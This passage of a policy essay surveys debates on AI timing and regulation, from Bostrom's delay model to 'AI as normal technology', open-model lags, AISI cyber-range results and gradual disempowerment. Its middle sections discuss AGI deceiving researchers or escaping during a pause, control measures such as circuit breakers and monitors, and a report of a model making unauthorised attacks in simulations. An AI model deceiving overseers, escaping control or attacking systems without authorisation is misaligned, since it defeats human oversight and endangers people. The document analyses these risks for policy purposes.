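Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the delay that Bostrom's model recommends. A LessWrong reader re-ran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended delay rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls to about 6%. These people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

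Another reader, habryka, called the paper's moral view sociopathic and objected to Bostrom treating it as a reasonable basis for society's decisions. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, and that his own earlier papers, which gave enormous weight to future people, were even further from how governments behave. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. That seems right, and re-running the model suggests that even a little concern matters.

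Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. This is a fair answer about families, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom again left for later work.

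One reader tested the go/no-go model with a case in which a government could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a launch that had a 97% chance of killing everyone, so the two options are equal in the model. Most people would find the first option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, and that some people also care about how unequal the results are. Both points are reasonable, but they are also reasons why a government can't decide on the basis of life expectancy alone.

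Other readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than early death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model can't represent this outcome, because in it a launch either kills people or greatly improves their lives.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without defending it as advice. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration anyway, Bostrom conceded this was plausible.

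Häggström's more important objection is about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss asking the people whose lives are at stake. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which Häggström thinks may go too far, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most ordinary people would be baffled if offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Kulveit had raised a similar worry, and Bostrom replied that analysing a choice can help whoever ends up making it. That is true, but people could not opt out of the launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

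### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They share Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful, so they expect one with the wrong goals to kill everyone. They think the wrong goals are almost certain, because good behaviour in training doesn't reveal what an AI would do with far more power. In their view, engineers couldn't learn from this accident as they do in other fields, because nobody would survive it.

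Even Bostrom's way of counting lives can support a very long delay if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. At a risk of 99%, his basic model recommends never launching if safety research makes no progress. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, the model recommends waiting 35 years, or 97 years with 3% discounting. But if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the wait is only about 16 years without discounting. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about both today's risk and safety research, and the case for a very long ban requires both kinds of pessimism unless later generations also count.

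Their argument also raises a serious problem for Bostrom's plan to build AGI quickly and pause before launching it. In his model, all the danger comes at launch, so researchers can keep a finished AGI in the laboratory for a year or more and study it safely. If the AGI could deceive them, escape or help build a more powerful successor, the danger would begin before anyone decided to launch. In Davidson and Houlden's median forecast, software doubles within 11 days of full automation, which would leave little time to recognise the right moment to stop. Someone who takes these possibilities seriously has good reason to stop well before AGI, even if that means giving up the extra safety progress Bostrom expects from having the real system.

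Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date that bans advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it, and research into better algorithms. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a similar agreement that would limit the computing power used for training, have inspectors monitor large clusters of AI chips, and restrict research that could get around these limits. Banning research is an unusual step, but a treaty that covered only chips would get weaker every year as software improved.

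Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to want to give up superintelligence for ever. Bostrom understands them as favouring it after a very long delay, perhaps with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. Most people alive today would probably die before then. This is a small loss for someone who thinks a launch would almost certainly kill them anyway, but an enormous one for someone who puts the risk at 10%, at least if superintelligence could cure ageing.

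### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early and nothing seemed to happen, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful surveillance system. The pause could also turn into a permanent ban that nobody had chosen.

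These dangers depend on how governments design the pause. A treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would cover algorithms and allow no military exemption, so it would avoid some of the dangers if countries complied. It would make others worse, because a strict worldwide ban would leave nowhere for AI development to continue and would be hard to undo. In response to the worry about surveillance, a LessWrong reader argued that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. This is a good reply for now, but it will become less convincing if dangerous systems eventually run on ordinary computers, which inspectors could find only by searching homes and offices.

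Bostrom sees the fewest dangers in a pause by the leading company, which could use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, while his model often recommends pausing for more than a year. A company that paused that long on its own would probably lose its lead before it finished. A pause longer than its lead would require its rivals to stop too.

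Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous AI, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. A permanent ban would need inspectors with the same powers, and the two countries would not have time to train them if they waited until AGI was nearly finished.

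## AI as normal technology: policy without the superintelligence assumption

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about when anyone should build superintelligence, but they all expect it to be extraordinarily powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a different forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but doubt that new capabilities will change the world quickly. They also expect people to be able to stop capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

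"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a worldview and a median expectation, and gives no equations or probabilities. It can still be compared with the formal models because it describes a chain of causes and what slows each step.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What limits the pace |
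|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods, such as language models | Cost of computing; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods | Unreliable AI; know-how that nobody has written down; slow trials in the real world |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Habits, training and safety rules |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

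DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely expand the trials any faster. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

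Even a reliable technology can take decades to bring large benefits. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines.

If most of the delay comes after invention, speeding up invention shortens it only slightly. Suppose a capability takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and ten to spread. AI that made invention ten times as fast would cut the total from 15 years to 13.2. This is why recursive self-improvement, which drives the growth equations and AI 2027, hardly appears in the essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

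In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI 2027 team replied that hospitals and courts are the wrong places to judge how fast AI is being adopted, because the boldest users set the pace. A doctor can consult ChatGPT without asking the hospital, and in one study 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor responded by citing an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Much of the other use was for chores such as transcribing notes.

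So far, evidence from the economy as a whole favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Derek Thompson notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work AI had seemed likely to take over.

The AI 2027 scenario depends much less on how quickly radiologists adopt AI than on how quickly AI companies, governments and armed forces do. AI companies can use their own models for research without a hospital committee's approval, and METR's estimate that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast suggests that AI spreads quickly there. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still say that the risks come mainly from deployment. But a model that writes code and runs experiments on its developer's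 computers is already acting on something important, whether or not the developer has released it.

### Why people might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate and their ancestors could not. The difference comes from tools and accumulated knowledge, as in Grace's comparison of a Stone Age genius with an ordinary modern American.

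On this account, people lose control of AI in two steps. Greater capability gives AI more power, and AI then uses that power against people. Those who worry about superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable, so they try to make sure that a powerful AI would have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring power. They find alignment too brittle to rely on, partly because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal.

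Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods for controlling AI from ordinary engineering. Developers can give an AI access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold, and monitor it with simpler, more reliable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI in these ways, much as factory workers now oversee machines.

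"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that companies will want to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had worse safety records and left the business. The essay gives social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to any one product, so neither customers nor regulators punished companies for them. The essay leaves out military AI, a large omission because a winner-takes-all race seems most plausible among armed forces.

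Supervision is easier if AI never becomes much more capable than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, and that it will far outperform such people at relatively few real tasks. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained human teams at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique on a web forum, objects that the comparison has a guaranteed result, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Teams of a person and a computer used to beat the best chess computers, but since about 2013 the person has contributed nothing. This suggests testing instead whether the person still improves the team's result. If not, the person's control is mostly a formality.

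The same critique cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by the middle of 2027. If so, the prediction about elections won't hold for much longer. The critique's evidence on persuasion is weaker. It describes a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in debates, but people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't show that AI can talk people into harming themselves.

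The AI 2027 team agree that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. For much more capable AI, they prefer a comparison with espionage, because an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It looks somewhat harder now, because AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

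### Resilience before restriction

The two forecasts lead to two kinds of policy, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, through measures such as licences, export controls on chips, or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. If a few projects might produce an uncontrollable superintelligence, governments have good reason to keep the number of projects small. If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor think the same restrictions would make things worse.

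"AI as Normal Technology" opposes licensing because it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. That would further concentrate wealth and political influence, which the paper treats as a greater worry than rogue machines. Thousands of products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would lose the access they need to study safety. If someone stole or copied a restricted model, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

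Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put defences where attacks arrive. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch even a bioterrorist who never used AI. They also want governments to hire technical staff, protect whistleblowers, require reports of AI accidents and build early-warning systems. These measures help under either forecast. The AI 2027 team also support many of them, consider themselves "maybe 75% allies" of Narayanan and Kapoor, and have since worked with them on a joint statement.

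The disagreement is about a further group of measures, including releasing open models, encouraging competition and spreading authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course. This fits badly with another of their principles, that governments should prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Changing course on an open model is also difficult, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

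The AI 2027 team find it odd to claim that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would help governments respond to surprises. They argue that a government trying to cut off terrorists' money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also say that hardly anyone in AI safety wants to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and that most actual proposals concern those companies or treaties between states. This weakens the charge that nonproliferation must concentrate power, though a licence that only a rich company could afford would still concentrate it.

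Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They don't think anyone can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy. The AI 2027 team reply that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore it. On one forecasting site, the middle half of estimates for nuclear war by 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. They also point to people who dismissed a global pandemic as unproven in early 2020. These comparisons are a good argument against waiting for certainty but a weaker one for expensive restrictions, since Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research on the risk and watch for signs of it.

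### What counts as extraordinary

Thompson called the original essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI but asked what would happen if it were wrong. He accepted its account of jobs and growth but not of safety. He argued that some of AI's dangerous abilities surprise even its developers, which could justify extraordinary regulations that keep companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

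Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied on 21 May in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They regard "extraordinary" as a matter of degree and give three marks of it:

- The measure is precautionary, so it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- The burden falls on parties who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
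- The government bypasses its normal processes, for example by using emergency powers or executive orders.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. By this standard, voluntary testing before release is fairly mild, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. Requiring government permission for every new model would be much more extreme.

The main practical argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is that restrictions on AI delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but it works to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and its basic methods are public. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on products, then on open models,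 and perhaps eventually on what researchers may publish or where they may work.

They also point to restrictions that governments later dropped. In the 1990s American officials tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these limits, and encryption came to protect online banking and shopping. Similarly, programs that search software for flaws have been far faster than people for years, and anyone can download them. They briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, but became core defensive tools because defenders could use them too.

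In the reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals can start using AI immediately, even if a hospital might take ten years to adopt it. The speed limits in the 2025 essay therefore don't protect against misuse, and the safety argument has to depend on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They warn that if the government doesn't improve, it may be forced into the extraordinary measures they oppose.

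### How long a restriction lasts

The claim about months has held up well. Sebastian Raschka, who researches language models, compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), the best open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Most of the major open models Raschka examined were two to six months behind closed ones when they came out.

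The gap is a little wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten the year before, but cautioned that this didn't predict how soon open models would match the latest advances. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which would be harder for developers to train for.

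These figures measure how far open models trail when Chinese companies are free to publish them, not what a restriction that included China could achieve. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) also reports that the White House has accused Chinese companies of illicitly training their models on the outputs of American ones. If that is common, keeping an American model off the market would also slow its imitators, and the restriction would delay open models by more than the gap suggests. But a government that restricts only its own companies should probably expect a delay of months.

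Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for it uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it or use a smaller and weaker model. But an open model might not refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, another leading Chinese model, refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that evaluators gave it.

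A delay of a few months can still be valuable, but it achieves very little unless defenders use it. Suppose a closed model can break into well-protected networks in June and an open model can do so by December. If hospitals and software companies get the closed model first, they have half a year to find and fix the vulnerabilities it could exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing before release could help in this way.

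### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Models' hacking ability has improved fast enough since their May essay to make that deadline look close. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in every time they finished a run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older one.

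The models had only a goal, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.2 Astra run had a median cost of $168 and took about 15 hours.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The researchers had also disabled one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but called it a significant step up. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*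 (2026), AISI thinks open models could have comparable abilities in 2027.

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and the UK, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and leaves defenders less time to respond. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that an AI-powered hack took some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience, and said that only the urgency of the advice was new. That supports investing in resilience, since security experts were already recommending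 the defences officials want.

AI also finds flaws in software, which can help attackers or defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubled the number of flaws people discover in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, and that attackers kept exploiting 1% of them. Attackers would then exploit 1,000 flaws a year instead of 500, even though the percentage stayed the same and most of the new flaws caused no harm.

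The 2025 essay said that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders, and that restricting it would backfire unless this balance changed. There is some recent support for the first claim. @IT describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to get help from closed models during a cyberattack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face defended itself with an open Chinese model instead.

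However, finding a flaw helps a defender only after someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public record listed 217 AI-found flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. Epoch AI found that an open model could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

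The most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's account follows from their own theory, because defenders have to go through all the slow stages of adoption, while attackers can skip most of them. Software companies with good engineers may well gain more from AI than criminals do, but a small hospital running old software probably won't. Officials now want organisations to install fixes within hours, which few hospitals could manage without new money and staff. The evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to invest in resilience more than it supports their confidence that society can build it in time.

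### Licensing without a licensing law

In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan saw signs that the American government was already moving towards controlling what AI companies may release. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and there were rumours of licensing requirements and of an executive order under which companies would volunteer their models for testing before release. Even a voluntary scheme could become a licensing system in practice. If the government used other powers to make one company withdraw a model, its competitors would have good reason to treat official approval as necessary.

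A forced withdrawal would have all three marks of an extraordinary measure if it came before anyone had demonstrated serious harm, targeted a developer instead of attackers, and relied on executive power without a new law from Congress. By late July, @IT reports, the White House was hinting at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, and 235 companies eventually signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected such demands to spread from closed models to open ones.

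Restrictions on hacking abilities may come too late in any case. Uren argued in June that open models had already made the debate about access to Anthropic's Mythos pointless. He read the Five Eyes warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals.

Voluntary testing before release could still help build resilience. If the tests showed officials which kinds of system a new model could break into, they could warn the hospitals and utilities that run those systems. Testing of this kind would have few features of an extraordinary measure and would be useful whether or not AI ever became superintelligent.

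## Arguments for caution that do not need superintelligence

Governments have reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, pointed out that existing AI had already made disinformation easier to produce and that AI well short of superintelligence could widen inequality, and wanted governments to concentrate on such familiar problems. Other researchers draw more drastic conclusions from premises almost as modest. Two economists argue that society may need decades to adopt AI safely even if it adds only a percentage point or two to economic growth. Others argue that people could permanently lose control of their future, or civilisation could collapse, even if no AI attempts a takeover.

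### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the industries using it suffer damage every year, and some of them can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. With the values chosen in the paper, an initial 20% chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one.

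A version with two periods shows when waiting is better. Suppose the new technology would bring an industry a gain of 10 in each period, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster before the second. An industry that had already adopted the technology would then be stuck with a net loss of 40. Adopting now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 10. Waiting gives up the first 10 but avoids the loss, so it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the industry should adopt now.

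If the technology becomes twice as powerful by the second period, both the later gain and the possible loss double. Adopting now is still worth 10, because 10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 10, but waiting is now worth 16. Waiting gives up the same 10 as before, but the expected loss from getting stuck has risen from 8 to 16, so a more productive technology can justify slower adoption. Industries that could lose less than 50 should still adopt immediately and the rest should wait, so the technology spreads gradually through the economy.

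The effect of productivity reverses when the damage is smaller than what the industry produces with the technology. People would then want the technology in the long run even after a disaster, so faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60 years. The second figure depends heavily on the discount rate of 4%. At that rate, postponing benefits that grow at 3.8% a year loses hardly any of their present value, but a permanent loss that grows at 3.8% has an enormous present value. At a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives about 36 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and 32 if it improves by 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster improvement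 eventually slows adoption, but at a 5% discount rate every industry has switched before that happens.

The 20% starting risk is also open to question. Acemoglu and Lensman began with a survey in which AI experts put existential risk at about 10%, then doubled it to allow for lesser misuses. Many of those experts were presumably imagining AI that does far more than raise growth by 0.6 points, so the 20% figure still depends partly on the assumption that AI will be powerful. If the starting risk is 2% instead, full adoption takes about 14 years at the slower rate of improvement and 23 at the faster one.

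Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If a company in the two-period example bore a quarter of the possible loss of 80, its expected loss would be only 4, and it would adopt at once to gain 10. With a tax of 12, equal to the expected loss that falls on everyone else, it would wait. But a single tax for all industries can't change which of them adopts first, and the order may be wrong. For instance, AI disinformation might be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a good record elsewhere.

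### When waiting teaches nothing

All this assumes that people learn about the danger while they wait. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with harms that show up only when people use the technology. If harms show up only through use, an industry that waited in the example with the more powerful technology would face the same 20% risk in the second period. Adopting then would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0, so waiting would be worth nothing, while adopting immediately would still be worth 10.

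Gans assumes that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. On that assumption, the best policy in the example is to adopt the technology in about 81% of the economy immediately. If industries could also switch back, they should all adopt it immediately.

The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. AISI could test hacking ability on a simulated network, but nobody can find out in a laboratory how ten years of chatbots will affect schools. Even when learning requires real use, 81% of schools seems far more than anyone would need to detect the harm. If a trial in 5% of them reliably revealed it, the trial would be worth 15.7 in the example, almost as much as learning without using chatbots in any school. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments for future work.

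Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). They find that regulators get the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast a technology may scale up and adjusting the cap as they learn more. This helps because regulators rarely know in advance how they will discover a harm.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, who later criticised Bostrom's timing model, and several co-authors described a gradual loss of control in the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. The paper argues that AI could remove these needs one by one.

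In the economy, companies replace workers, and later managers, with AI, because a company that keeps people in jobs AI does better or more cheaply loses business to competitors that use AI. In culture, AI makes more of what people read and watch, and some people turn to it for companionship, so people have less say in which ideas spread. The state may come to depend on automated companies for its revenue and on AI for its administration and security.

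Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers and 20% from taxes on companies. It needs its workers to be healthy, educated and cooperative. If automation reverses those shares, the government has more to lose by upsetting a few AI companies than by neglecting most of its citizens. Something similar happens in countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers have less need to tax people and so less need to please them. Citizens might still vote, but they would get much of their information from AI and could no longer threaten to strike.

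The changes also reinforce one another. Rich automated companies can lobby for rules that favour further automation, and AI-made media can make those rules popular.

This process can happen without any AI seizing power. Every AI can do exactly what its owner asks, and owners can have a sensible reason for each decision they delegate, so making AI obedient isn't enough to prevent it. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a defence of the argument, argues that it matters whom the AI would be obeying, since weaker AI may already have changed the companies and governments that give the instructions by the time anyone builds superintelligence.

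Owning part of the AI industry might not protect people for long either. England's aristocracy had land and political connections when industrialisation began, but others gained most of the new wealth.

It isn't clear how slow "gradual" disempowerment would be. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi compares the idea to a slow takeoff, which is slow only relative to scenarios in which AI takes over suddenly. The defence of the argument also includes the concession that it matters most if people don't lose control quickly first.

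### Harms that compound

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Institutions break down in this accumulative scenario, whereas in Kulveit's they keep running but stop serving people.

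Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts. Hackers use AI to take over household devices and attack infrastructure with them, and small laboratories can design deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the citizens censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

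Then a cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets crash, and people riot. Governments can't calm them because nobody trusts official information any more. Countries absorbed in their own crises fail to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The attack does so much damage because earlier harms have reduced society's capacity to recover. Suppose each of five problems removes 20% of the remaining capacity, and repairing a blackout would take half of the original capacity. After three problems, 51% is left, just enough to recover from the blackout. After four, 41% is left, and the same blackout causes a collapse. Someone who studied each problem separately would see five moderate harms and no existential risk. Kasirzadeh therefore objects to treating AI's social and existential risks as unrelated.

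Kasirzadeh's account is weakest on why the collapse would be permanent. Past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly. But most economies recovered, so it is little evidence that a worldwide disruption would be irreversible.

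### Would people resist?

Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both emphasise feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the damage. People notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

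Jedlička adds that countries will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may cope with job losses better than the United States. These differences make global and permanent disempowerment less likely, since people in one country could learn from what went wrong in another.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. If society in the earlier example repairs half the damage from each problem before the next arrives, five problems leave it with 59% of its capacity instead of 33%, and it survives the blackout. Neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh measures the speed of repair.

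Jedlička's examples are less reassuring than they seem. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, as he acknowledges. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed them, but Kulveit and his co-authors describe a world in which employers no longer need people. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before most people have felt much harm. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect AI to help governments suppress a later revolt. Jedlička himself thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives, which would be a different danger from the scenario of slow decline that he criticises.

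### Evidence that might settle it

Both accounts of gradual harm are hard to test. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need ways to calculate how small risks combine, and suggests computer simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice each small loss of control until they had already given up their authority. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

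Permanence is especially hard to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it. They might still be numerous and prosperous. A survey could show that people have less influence over their governments than ten years ago, but not that they will never recover it.

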